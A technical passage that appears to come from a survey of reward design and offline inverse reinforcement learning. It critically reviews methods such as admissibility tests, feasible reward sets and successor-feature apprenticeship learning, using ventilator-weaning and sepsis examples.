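To repair a reward, the researchers repeatedly train a policy, work out the inequalities, and find the weights that satisfy them while staying as close as possible to the designer's proposal. They add small random changes in each round, a technique called follow-the-perturbed-leader that Huang and colleagues also used. The method returns the average of the weights over all rounds and a policy that chooses at random among those trained.

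The acceptable reward closest to a rejected one lies on the edge of the acceptable set, where the experts do as badly as Δc permits. Switching to it may not change the learner's behaviour. A penalty of 0.79 passes the test, but the learner keeps choosing the pushy policy until the penalty exceeds 1.11.

The search also assumes that the set is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two admissible rewards is also admissible. Huang and colleagues show that the consistent set is convex, but that an approximate solver can cause the oracle to give wrong answers. The oracle might accept two similar rewards and then reject their midpoint because the solver happened to find a better policy for the midpoint.

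Prasad and colleagues state that the evaluable set is also convex, but their proof treats μ as fixed even though it changes with the weights. Suppose fast driving and gentle driving are both common in the data and a balanced style is rare. A reward for speed alone and a reward for comfort alone both pass. Their average fails because it favours the balanced style, which cannot be evaluated from the data. If the balanced style has feature expectations of (6, 6) and a cautious estimate of (2, 2), then with Δe = 0.4 the oracle returns 1.6w₁ + 1.6w₂ ≤ 0. This inequality excludes both rewards that passed, so the search can discard good candidates even with an exact solver.

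### Results on simulated tasks

The simplest test used a map on which the agent should move to the top-right corner. The true reward was 0.5x + 0.5y, and the 1,000 recorded trajectories came from a policy that sometimes moved left by mistake. With Δc = 3, the true weights were the only ones tried that passed the consistency test. With Δc = 17, about half of those tried passed. Setting Δe to 0.1 also left only the true weights. This is encouraging, but a designer who does not know the true reward cannot tell whether 3 or 17 is the right threshold.

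The map also showed a weakness in the evaluability test. Rewards for moving left were easier to evaluate than rewards for moving down, because the recorded mistakes were all to the left. The test therefore favours rewards for behaviour that appears in the data, including the experts' mistakes.

Prasad and colleagues then tried three standard tasks. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to reverse up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. In Acrobot, a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line. In the HIV simulator, the policy can give either of two drugs, both or neither. The researchers tightened the thresholds until exactly three weight vectors passed in each task.

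| Task | Features, in order | Weights that passed | Δc | Δe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position, velocity, goal reached | (0, 0.2, 0.8), (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), (0.4, −0.4, 0.2) | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Acrobot | Angle of first link (cosine), its speed, goal reached | (−0.2, 0, 0.8), (−0.8, −0.2, 0), (−0.2, −0.2, 0.6) | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| HIV | Virus, immune cells, drugs | (0, 0.4, 0.6), (−0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (−0.2, 0.4, −0.4) | 1.20 | 0.28 |

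Most of the Mountain Car and Acrobot vectors put a large weight on reaching the goal. The exceptions look like reward shaping. The third Mountain Car vector rewards negative velocity, which may encourage the car to reverse first, and the second Acrobot vector puts no weight on the goal and rewards moving the first link. The researchers infer this from the weights and give no learning speeds to support it.

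The HIV results are less reassuring. Two of the three vectors have a positive weight on drugs and the third has a negative one, so even the strictest thresholds don't determine whether the reward should encourage or discourage treatment.

The search for a nearby reward did better on the HIV task. It started with weights of equal size on virus, immune cells and drugs (−0.33, 0.33, −0.33) and reached (−0.11, 0.57, −0.32) after 20 rounds. The weights on virus and immune cells moved closer to their true values of −0.1 and 0.5. The paper prints the true weight on drugs as +0.4, although the reward it describes penalises drugs. When the initial reward counted only immune cells, the search added small penalties for virus and drugs.

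An earlier preprint by the same researchers, *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (2019), reports the same final HIV weights, even though it uses a different consistency formula and different thresholds. At the setting used for this task, that formula did not limit how far the learned policy's value could exceed the experts', so it is hard to credit the consistency test with the improvement.

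### Weaning patients from ventilators

The method grew out of the difficulty of setting the weights in a reward. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017) combined vital signs, time on the ventilator and successful extubation (removal of the breathing tube) in one reward with seven constants. They found that the learned policy was very sensitive to the relative weights and called for a more principled way to set them.

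The later study covers 6,883 admissions from MIMIC-III, with 3,000 for training and 3,883 for testing. Every hour, the policy decides whether the patient should be on or off the ventilator. The reward has three features, all of them penalties:

- time on the ventilator beyond 48 hours
- taking a patient off who later needs reintubation
- abnormal vital signs while the patient is off the ventilator

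With Δc = 1.8 and Δe = 0.4, the admissible rewards clustered at large negative weights on the first penalty. In other words, they paid for keeping patients on the ventilator longer. Prasad and colleagues attribute this to clinicians' caution about weaning. (The printed formula for this feature has a minimum where the description calls for a maximum. Taken literally, the feature is a bonus for ventilation in the first 48 hours, which would reverse the interpretation.)

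A designer who cared only about shortening ventilation would propose the weights (1, 0, 0). The search changed these to (0.72, 0.14, 0.14), adding penalties for reintubation and instability, and the effective sample size of the test data rose from 8 to 14. In the preprint, the new weights are (0.82, 0.13, 0.05) and the effective sample size rises from 2.0 to 13.3. The next table shows the published weights and the sample sizes from both versions.

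| Starting reward | Final weights | Effective sample size, published | Effective sample size, preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration only | (0.72, 0.14, 0.14) | 8 → 14 | 2.0 → 13.3 |
| Reintubation only | (−0.07, 0.77, 0.16) | 304 → 352 | 24.6 → 32.7 |
| Instability only | (0.15, −0.21, 0.66) | 32 → 37 | 113.1 → 119.1 |
| Equal weights | (0.24, 0.51, 0.25) | 16 → 33 | 79.9 → 95.6 |

The sample size rose every time, so the search seems to find policies that the data represent better. But the designer's starting reward matters far more than the search. In the published figures, changing the starting reward raises the sample size from 8 to as much as 304, while the search at best roughly doubles it. The two versions also differ on which starting reward is easiest to evaluate.

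An effective sample size of 14 is still tiny. If a tenth of patients needed reintubation, an estimate from 14 patients would have a standard error of 8 percentage points. The researchers had also already shortened the test trajectories to about 20 time steps, whereas a five-day stay contains 120 hourly decisions.

One of the final rewards is plainly unacceptable because it encourages taking patients off the ventilator too early. The search that produced it started from instability alone and gave the reintubation penalty a weight of −0.21. A designer could prevent this by requiring all three weights to be non-negative, but neither test includes that requirement.

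Another problem is that the discount factor is 0.9 per hour. If a record begins when ventilation does, everything after the first 48 hours carries 0.9^48, or 0.6%, of the total weight, so a penalty that starts at 48 hours hardly affects the values that the tests compare.

### What the tests can miss

The consistency test compares values, so a policy can pass while acting very differently from the experts, as the pushy driver did. Comparing actions would not be enough, because similar actions can lead to very different states. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, 2025) therefore keeps whole sequences of states and actions within the data. The method reduced estimated mortality by 78% compared with clinicians, but a reduction this large is as suspect as the sepsis estimates discussed earlier.

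In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) have clinicians examine individual cases in which a learned model recommends unexpectedly aggressive treatment. This could expose behaviour that looks harmless when cases are averaged, and it would complement a test based on values.

A more basic limitation is that the method can only reweight the features it has. Prasad and colleagues suspect that the designer omitted a constraint, but no choice of weights can supply that constraint if no feature expresses it. The search may then find weights that imitate the constraint's effects. For example, the 2017 ventilator study notes that some patients cannot protect their airway because of muscle weakness, which charts may not record. Clinicians who see this keep the patient on the ventilator. A search restricted to the three penalties can account for their decision only by reducing the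 penalty for long ventilation, or even rewarding it, for every patient.

The method can also reject a correct reward if the experts' behaviour is flawed. Suppose the hospital in the earlier ventilator example really does intend a penalty of 5 for a reintubation, so that early weaning is best. After we add 10 to make the values positive, early weaning is worth 5.5 and usual practice 4.5. The ratio is 0.82, and with Δc = 1.2 the test rejects the correct reward. The test cannot distinguish a careless designer from overcautious clinicians, because both produce the same result. A larger Δc gives the designer more freedom to correct the clinicians, but also to make mistakes.

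The choice of patients adds to this difficulty, because the data include only people who left hospital alive. Prasad and colleagues argued in 2017 that deaths in intensive care are largely due to factors beyond weaning. Even if that is true on average, the data exclude any case in which a weaning decision contributed to a death.

Prasad and colleagues suggest modelling the differences between clinicians, so that a policy can learn from the best of them instead of the average. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding demonstrations from several less skilled experts can greatly narrow the set of compatible rewards. However, the method also needs demonstrations from an optimal expert, and a hospital may not know which clinician that is.

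Another option is to judge a reward by patients' outcomes instead of clinicians' choices. *medR* has a language model write several candidate rewards and scores each one partly by how well its total correlates with survival and stable organ function in the records. This avoids treating current practice as the standard, but it brings back confounding by severity. A reward that penalises treatment may correlate well with survival even if withholding treatment does harm.

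*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025), another recent ventilator paper, uses a reward developed with clinicians and based on ventilator-free days and healthy physiological ranges. Redesigning the reward in this way can add a missing feature, which searching over the weights of existing features cannot do. In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup call reward design the bottleneck for clinical reinforcement learning and want researchers to benchmark rewards and publish them as contributions in their own right.

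### Improvement through repeated deployment

Prasad and colleagues propose gradual improvement in response to the experts' caution. They do not expect one admissible reward to lead straight to the ideal policy, and their preprint describes reward design in safety-critical settings as "necessarily an iterative process of deployment and evaluation". A hospital would adopt a policy slightly different from current practice and record what happens. The new records would cover behaviour that the old ones lacked, so some rewards that had failed the evaluability test would now pass, and the hospital could then make another small change to its policy.

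This might mean weaning a few patients off ventilators slightly earlier than usual. If they did well, the next dataset would contain enough early weaning to evaluate a policy that did more of it. Small steps also limit the harm from any one mistake.

But this plan no longer relies on a fixed dataset, and each round amounts to a clinical trial. A digital twin, which simulates an individual patient's heart and lungs, could screen policies first. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to check ventilator settings learned offline, though this check covers only the responses that the twin simulates correctly.

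Repetition also weakens the consistency test, because after the first round each new policy is compared with the previous policy instead of the experts' behaviour. If each policy may earn up to 1.1 times the specified reward of the one before, the fifth may earn 1.61 times what the experts' behaviour earned. A hospital with a wrong reward could pass the test every time and still end up far from its clinicians' original practice. To prevent this, it would have to keep that practice as a baseline and compare outcomes that the reward leaves out, such as deaths after discharge.

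## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour alone, whereas the tests in the previous section started from a reward the designer had proposed. One choice reveals little about the reward, as the invented ventilator example shows. Usual practice scores 5 + 0.10c and early weaning scores 3 + 0.30c, where lower is better and c is the penalty for a reintubation, measured in days of ventilation. If the clinicians always choose usual practice, and this is the best choice by their own standards, c must be at least 10. Their behaviour fits a penalty of 10, 15 or 1,000 equally well, and watching them treat more patients in the same way would not narrow the range.

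Even this conclusion depends on fixing the penalty for a ventilator day at 1. Otherwise, a reward of zero for everything also fits the demonstrations, because it makes every policy optimal. A reward function that rewards each day on the ventilator and ignores reintubations fits too. Prasad and colleagues found rewards of this kind among those that passed their tests.

### Harmless ambiguities and harmful ones

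Potential-based shaping, described earlier as a safe way to reward progress, also creates ambiguity about the reward. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, the potential Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. An observer who sees only the best actions therefore cannot tell the original reward from the shaped one.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a map with three states. An agent can go straight from the start to the end or stop halfway. The numbers in the table below are invented. The halfway state has a potential of 20, and the other two have a potential of 0.

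| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to end | 5 | 5 |
| Start to halfway | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 |
| Halfway to end | 2 | 2 − 20 = −18 |
| Value of stopping halfway, γ = 0.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Value of stopping halfway, γ = 0.8 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

The direct route is better under both rewards when the discount factor is 0.9, the value used for the shaping. At 0.8, the stop is better under the shaped reward, so the two rewards are interchangeable only if the discount factor stays the same.

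Demonstrations may also fail to show how the reward for an action depends on its outcome. Suppose that removing a breathing tube succeeds 80% of the time and that leaving it in has a reward of 0. One reward function gives 1 for a successful removal and −3 for a failed one. Another gives −0.5 for a success and 3 for a failure. Removal averages 0.2 under both, so it is the better choice either way, and the clinicians' choices cannot show which function is right. If better care then halves the failure rate to 10%, the averages become 0.6 and −0.15. A learner with the second function would now leave the tube in, because failures would be too rare for their reward to offset the penalty for successes.

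*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by any combination of shaping, moving reward between possible next states without changing the expected reward, and multiplying by a positive number. These differences are harmless if the new policy faces the same transition probabilities and discount factor as the demonstrator.

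Moving reward between outcomes becomes harmful when the transition probabilities change. Shaping is safer because the potentials cancel along any route. But many algorithms learn a reward R(s,a) that ignores the next state, so any shaping in it uses the next potential averaged under the old transition probabilities. These terms no longer cancel when the probabilities change. Using a learned reward in a hospital ward with different patients therefore carries a risk that using it in the original ward does not.

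### The feasible reward set

One response to the ambiguity is to pick a single reward by some further rule, as the algorithms in the next section do. Another is to describe the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal. In the ventilator example, with the cost of a day fixed at 1, this set consists of all penalties of 10 or more.

The original definition, from 2021, requires the expert's action to be optimal in every state. This is impossible to check offline, because the records contain no expert actions in states the expert never reached. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, require only that the expert's policy has the highest possible value from the usual starting states:

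feasible set = { R : V_R(π_E) = max over π of V_R(π) }

Here π_E is the expert's policy and V_R is value under the reward R. A feasible reward may favour any action in a state the expert never visits, as long as going there is not worth more than following the expert. This is harmless for a policy that starts where the expert started and acts as the expert did, but it could cause harm if patients began to arrive in states the expert never visited.

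Being in the feasible set is a weak reason to choose a reward, though. The zero reward is in every feasible set, and training on it does not favor the expert's behavior over any other.

### Actions that nobody recorded

Even if a learner ignores unvisited states, it must know what the alternatives lead to before it can check that the expert's action is the best. The expert's records contain only the actions the expert took, so Lazzati and colleagues assume a second dataset, collected by a behaviour policy that may also try other actions.

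Even unlimited data don't reveal the consequences of an action that was never tried, so Lazzati and colleagues replace the feasible set with two sets that the data can determine. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that fit the demonstrations under every transition model consistent with the data, and the super-feasible set contains those that fit under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them.

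In the ventilator example, suppose the designer knows everything except the reintubation rate q after early weaning. Usual practice is best if 5 + 0.10c ≤ 3 + qc, or equivalently (q − 0.10)c ≥ 2. For the table, we assume that the penalty c is not negative.

| Reintubation rate after early weaning | Penalties that certainly fit | Penalties that may fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | None | 2.2 or more |
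| Between 20% and 40% | 20 or more | 6.7 or more |
| Between 25% and 35% | 13.3 or more | 8 or more |
| Exactly 30% | 10 or more | 10 or more |

The top row describes a hospital whose clinicians never weaned anyone early. No penalty is certain to fit, because early weaning might be safe, in which case usual practice would waste two days. Lazzati and colleagues prove a general version of this under the heading "A Bitter Lesson". If the only data come from the expert, every reward that is certain to fit must give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. Such a reward cannot represent an expert who accepts a lower reward now for a higher one later, as the clinicians do when they accept two more days of ventilation. Inverse reinforcement learning then has little advantage over copying the expert's actions.

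### A pessimistic estimate and its appetite for data

With limited data, an algorithm has to estimate the two sets. Lazzati and colleagues' simpler algorithm, IRLO, treats the observed transition frequencies as exact. If 25% of a small group needed reintubation after early weaning when the true rate is 30%, IRLO would calculate a threshold of 13.3 instead of 10 and wrongly exclude a penalty of 12.

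Their other algorithm, PIRLO, is pessimistic. It considers all transition models close enough to the observed frequencies, as the table does with its ranges. It includes a reward in the first set only if the reward fits under all of these models, and excludes it from the second only if it fits under none. A small dataset makes the answer less precise, but with high probability the true feasible set still contains the first set and lies within the second. Lazzati and colleagues call this property inclusion monotonicity.

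A designer can use PIRLO to check a proposed reward. If the reintubation rate is between 20% and 40%, the clinicians' behaviour is inconsistent with a penalty of 5 and certainly consistent with a penalty of 25, but the data cannot settle whether it is consistent with a penalty of 15. Unlike the tests of Prasad and colleagues, this check explicitly identifies such undecided cases. Like those tests, it uses the experts as the standard.

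Coverage determines how much data this takes. Estimating a rate of 30% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence requires about 80 patients, and estimating it to within 5 points requires about 320. If clinicians wean only one patient in a hundred early, finding that many early-weaned patients requires about 8,000 and 32,000 records, respectively.

The general bounds have the same character. The number of expert trajectories only has to be large enough to reveal every state the expert visits, which is roughly

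ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the probability of the rarest expert visit and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For ρ = 1% and δ = 5%, this is about 300 trajectories, and for ρ = 0.1% it is about 3,000. The number of trajectories needed from the behaviour policy grows with 1/ε², where ε is the accepted error in the estimated sets, and with the number of state-action pairs that this policy visits. More varied data therefore take longer to learn from, but they also bring the two sets closer together.

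PIRLO's guarantee adds a term to the bound on how much data it needs. The term is proportional to H⁶/(ρ_b ε²), where H is the number of steps in the task and ρ_b is the lowest probability that the behaviour policy gives to any of the expert's choices. Doubling the number of steps multiplies this term by 64. These bounds are upper limits, and Lazzati and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm would need less data. Their analysis also covers only tasks with a small number of states and assumes that the expert is exactly optimal.

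### Experts who make mistakes

Real clinicians disagree with one another and sometimes err. The usual way to allow for this is Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action rises with its value:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s,a))

Q* is the best achievable return after taking the action, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Mistakes are informative under this model because people make them less often when they lose more value. Suppose the clinicians choose usual practice for 73% of patients. The odds are then about e to 1, so β times the difference in Q* between the two options is about 1. If β = 1, then 0.2c − 2 ≈ 1, which gives a single estimate of the penalty c, about 15.

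But β is an assumption. With β = 0.5 the same records give a penalty of 20 instead of 15, and with β = 2 they give 12.5. Usual practice is still the better choice under all three penalties, so a wrong β does no harm in this hospital. In a ward where the break-even penalty was 14, however, a penalty of 12.5 would lead to early weaning and 15 would not.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the general result that the behaviour of experts of this kind determines the reward up to shaping, if the transition probabilities and discount factor are known. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward can take any value where the expert never goes.

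Skalse and Abate (2022) showed that if a learner assumes people act optimally, no error in that assumption is harmless. A learner that assumes noisy rationality still finds the right optimal policies if people choose the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. It can therefore handle random lapses, but not a habit that makes a wrong action the most common one. It ranks all policies correctly only if the error is confined to β, which sets how noisy it assumes people's choices are.

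### Small errors in the model

In their 2022 analysis, Skalse and Abate could determine only whether a learned reward was equivalent to the true one. They presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor or transition model would lead to a reward similar to the true one, but left the question for later work. In their 2024 paper, they measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

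Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible. The same holds for transition probabilities, and both results apply to the optimal and the noisily rational models. They matter particularly in offline learning, because the transition probabilities are estimated from limited data and are always slightly wrong. The clinicians' discount factor is also unknown, and estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

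A third theorem shows that tiny errors in recorded choices can reverse the inferred reward when noisily rational people have very weak preferences, because such people choose almost at random. Excluding small rewards does not remove the problem, because a large shaping term can make a reward big without affecting behaviour.

These are worst cases, and the three-state example suggests how extreme they have to be. The rewards on the map are no larger than 5, but to change the best route, the potential must exceed 14 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.8, and 122 when they are 0.9 and 0.89. An algorithm that penalises large rewards, or builds rewards from a few sensible features, would seldom learn one with such large terms that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their results, but the restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies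 it. Although the theorems do not show that learned rewards are usually bad, they do show that a good fit to behaviour guarantees little by itself.

### Goals and irrationality

The natural remedy for a crude model of the demonstrator is to learn a better one from the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this cannot work without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. Many pairs produce the same behaviour, as with clinicians who always choose usual practice:

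| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| −1 per day, −15 per reintubation | Chooses the best option |
| −1 per day, −5 per reintubation | Counts every reintubation three times |
| +1 per day, +15 per reintubation | Chooses the worst option |
| Zero | Always chooses usual practice |

The practical problem is telling the first two rows apart. If the clinicians are overcautious, perhaps because a reintubation reflects badly on them, the right penalty is 5 and early weaning is best. More records would not distinguish this bias from a considered judgement that a reintubation is worth 15 days. Observing the clinicians in other settings would not help either if they had the same bias there.

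The usual scientific preference for simple explanations does not rule out the last two rows, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. By this measure, "zero reward, and always does this" is very simple, because it needs hardly more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to contain in some form. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs, so a reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

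A realistic account is longer because it must specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step with examples rather than a proof, noting for instance that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. The argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest. But the point about minus signs depends very little on these assumptions, and it is enough to show that simplicity cannot identify the reward.

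Resolving this ambiguity requires an assumption about people that their behaviour does not prove, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. Assuming that clinicians do not want reintubations would eliminate the third row. Choosing between the first two rows requires a judgement about which clinical decisions are mistakes, which the treatment records cannot supply.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that someone teaching a robot may attend to some features of a task and neglect others, so its method gives each feature its own rationality parameter. The robot then asks for more demonstrations in which the person attends to the neglected features, and treats their choices on those features as more reliable. Without this distinction, a robot could wrongly infer that the person doesn't care about a feature they simply weren't attending to. The method needs a person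 who can give new demonstrations, which a fixed dataset does not provide.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Poiani and colleagues showed that less skilled demonstrators can narrow the feasible set, but they also needed an optimal one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove that requirement. For each demonstrator k, the designer declares an upper limit ε_k on how far that person falls short of the best policy. A reward remains feasible if it respects every limit:

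V_R(π_k) ≥ max over π of V_R(π) − ε_k for every k

This is the inequality behind the consistent reward polytope of Huang and colleagues, with a separate tolerance for each person. Kim and colleagues also fix the total size of the reward, so shrinking all the weights no longer makes the test easier to pass.

In the ventilator example, suppose one team always follows usual practice, another always weans early, and the designer declares that each is at most 1 short of the best. Usual practice falls short by 2 − 0.2c when the penalty c is below 10, so c must be at least 5. Early weaning falls short by 0.2c − 2 when c is above 10, so c can be at most 15. Because the teams act differently, together they limit c to between 5 and 15, whereas the first team alone gave only the lower bound.

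Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators can shrink the set of remaining rewards but never enlarge it. They also give two conditions under which the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under the remaining rewards. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that policy. The second doesn't require any demonstrator to be good, but their mistakes must differ enough that every seriously wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's limit.

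Researchers tested the second condition on a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that assumes noisy rationality and fits one reward to all the data, the shortfall barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators often do, including their common mistakes.

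They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to judge answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to calculation tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. With demonstrations from all five, the model preferred a correct answer to a slightly flawed one 75% of the time, up from 64% with one demonstrator. The standard method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

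The result depends heavily on the declared limits. If the true penalty in the ventilator example is 5, usual practice falls short by 1. A designer who was too confident in both teams and declared limits of 0.5 would get a range from 7.5 to 12.5, which excludes the true penalty. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring validation performance, but a hospital would need to know the intended reward, or a good substitute, to measure that performance. The demonstrators in both experiments also had complementary gaps in their knowledge. Clinicians who trained together may share the same mistakes, in which case adding more of them would rule out few additional rewards.

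### Watching experts under different conditions

Observing clinicians in more than one environment can reveal preferences that a single environment does not. Suppose that for younger patients early weaning still saves 2 days but raises the reintubation rate by only 10 percentage points, so their break-even penalty is 20. If the clinicians wean these patients early and keep the others on usual practice, the penalty must lie between 10 and 20. A third group with a break-even point of 15 would halve the range, but one with a break-even point of 50 would reveal nothing new.

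The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that sufficiently different environments guarantee a transferable reward even if they do not fully determine the reward. The proof requires the environments' transition matrices to be linearly independent. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their algorithm first observes the expert in each available environment. It then repeatedly selects the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour in at least one available environment.

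After this warm-up, the largest loss in any listed environment shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and the rate does not depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the list, part of the loss may never disappear, because it comes from aspects of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals.

The next table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The researchers generated the environments at random, each with 20 states and 5 actions. The ten training environments differed from one another either evenly or unevenly.

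| Method | Even differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Actively choosing environments helped mainly when some were much more informative than others. With only one training environment, inferring a reward did worse than copying actions, even though transfer to new conditions is a common argument for inferring a reward. The version without a warm-up did best, although the guarantee does not cover it.

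In a test with 100 mazes, this version needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the other squares are equally worthless.

Villin and colleagues assume a noisily rational expert with a known β, and their guarantees get worse in proportion to how far the expert departs from that model. Their method also requires an expert who can demonstrate the task on request. A hospital with a fixed dataset can only look for variation already in its records, such as patient groups with different risks or the arrival of a better ventilator. This variation narrows the range of possible rewards if the clinicians wanted the same things throughout. If clinicians in one ward fear reintubation more than those in another, the differences in their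 choices reflect different goals, and combining the records could exclude the reward that either group intended.

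## Inferring a reward from demonstrations without a simulator

Most algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning guess a reward, find the best policy for it, compare that policy's behaviour with the expert's, adjust the reward so that the expert scores higher than the policy, and repeat. Finding the best policy and measuring its behaviour normally require a simulator, because the algorithm has to run a policy to see what it does.

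In Abbeel and Ng's version, the adjustment chooses the shortest weight vector w for which the expert beats every policy found so far by at least 1:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ_j + 1 for every earlier policy j

Suppose the expert in the earlier driving example is the patient driver, whose feature expectations for speed and tailgating are (60, 2). The other available policies are the pushy driver, with (80, 20), and staying parked, with (0, 0). The first guess rewards only speed.

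| Round | Weights on speed and tailgating | Best policy | Its feature expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | Pushy | (80, 20) |
| 2 | (−0.028, −0.025) | Parked | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0.019, −0.077) | Patient | (60, 2) |

The second set of weights penalises both speed and tailgating, because the pushy driver drove faster and tailgated more than the expert. The best policy under these weights is to park, and comparing that policy with the expert's driving shows that speed should have a positive weight. The final weights are proportional to (1, −4), while the intended ones are (1, −2). Many other sets of weights also fit the expert's behaviour, but this one produces a patient driver.

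The expert's records supply only the last row of feature expectations. The algorithm could get the other two rows by running the pushy and parked policies in a simulator. Without one, it has to estimate those rows or use a method that doesn't need them.

### Estimating feature expectations from records

Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, estimate them from the expert's own records. Let μ^π(s,a) be the discounted feature totals that follow from taking action a in state s and then obeying policy π. For a recorded move from s to s′,

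μ^π(s,a) ≈ φ(s,a) + γ Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) μ^π(s′,a′)

The features φ(s,a) and the next state come from the recorded data, while the next action a′ comes from the new policy. A neural network, the deep successor feature network (DSFN), learns μ^π by reducing the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. LSTD-μ, a method from 2011, treated the problem the same way but used a linear formula, which made it very sensitive to the choice of features and to gaps in the data.

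The network's estimates are unreliable when the new policy chooses an action a′ that no expert took. If it tailgates, for example, the records contain nothing to correct the estimate of what tailgating leads to, and the error spreads to earlier states. Lee and colleagues therefore start the loop from a policy close to the expert's. They train a separate network to predict both the expert's action and the next state, then use its predicted actions as the first policy and its inner layers as the features φ, which avoids choosing features by hand.

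They tested DSFN on Mountain Car, Acrobot and a pole-balancing task, using 1 to 1,000 recorded episodes. It came close to expert performance with about a tenth of the data that LSTD-μ and another older method, SCIRL, needed. It also did at least as well as the imitation network alone.

The medical test used 17,898 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The policy chose one of five vasopressor doses every four hours, for at most 20 steps. The table shows how often each method's first choice matched the clinician's.

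| Method | Match with clinicians |
|---|---|
| Imitation network that starts the loop | 80% |
| DSFN | 79% |
| LSTD-μ | 39% |
| SCIRL | 36% |
| Imitation without predicting the next state | 29% |
| Random choice | 20% |

DSFN, LSTD-μ and SCIRL all started from the same imitation network. DSFN kept that network's accuracy, while the two older methods lost about half of it. But the network reached that accuracy without any reward, and DSFN did not converge without starting from it. Lee and colleagues reply that copying the clinicians was never the goal. They argue that if a policy derived from the learned reward matches the clinicians, the reward can reproduce their behaviour.

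The match rate may also be easy to achieve. Doctors in the AI Clinician study gave vasopressors 17% of the time. If the share was similar here, a policy that never gave the drug would match about 83% of decisions.

The learned reward favours a high dose when blood pressure is low, heart rate is high or platelets are scarce, and clinicians found these patterns sensible. But vasopressors do not raise platelet counts. A low count more likely reflects how ill the patient is, so this part of the reward seems to describe when clinicians give the drug rather than what they hope to achieve with it. Lazzati and colleagues' "bitter lesson" supports this reading, since records from the expert alone give little basis for separating a goal from a habit.

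### Reward extrapolation error

Later methods represent the reward with a neural network, which can express much more than a weighted sum of features but can also take almost any value in states the demonstrations do not cover. In *CLARE*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the term "reward extrapolation error" for the resulting failure, in which the learned reward misdescribes the task in unfamiliar states and misguides the agent there.

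Suppose the recorded drivers never leave the road, and the network happens to assign a high reward to driving on the verge. With a simulator, the learner would drive on the verge, the comparison would show that experts never do, and the next adjustment would lower the reward. An offline learner can only try driving on the verge in a model of the environment learned from data, and that model may also be wrong about what happens there.

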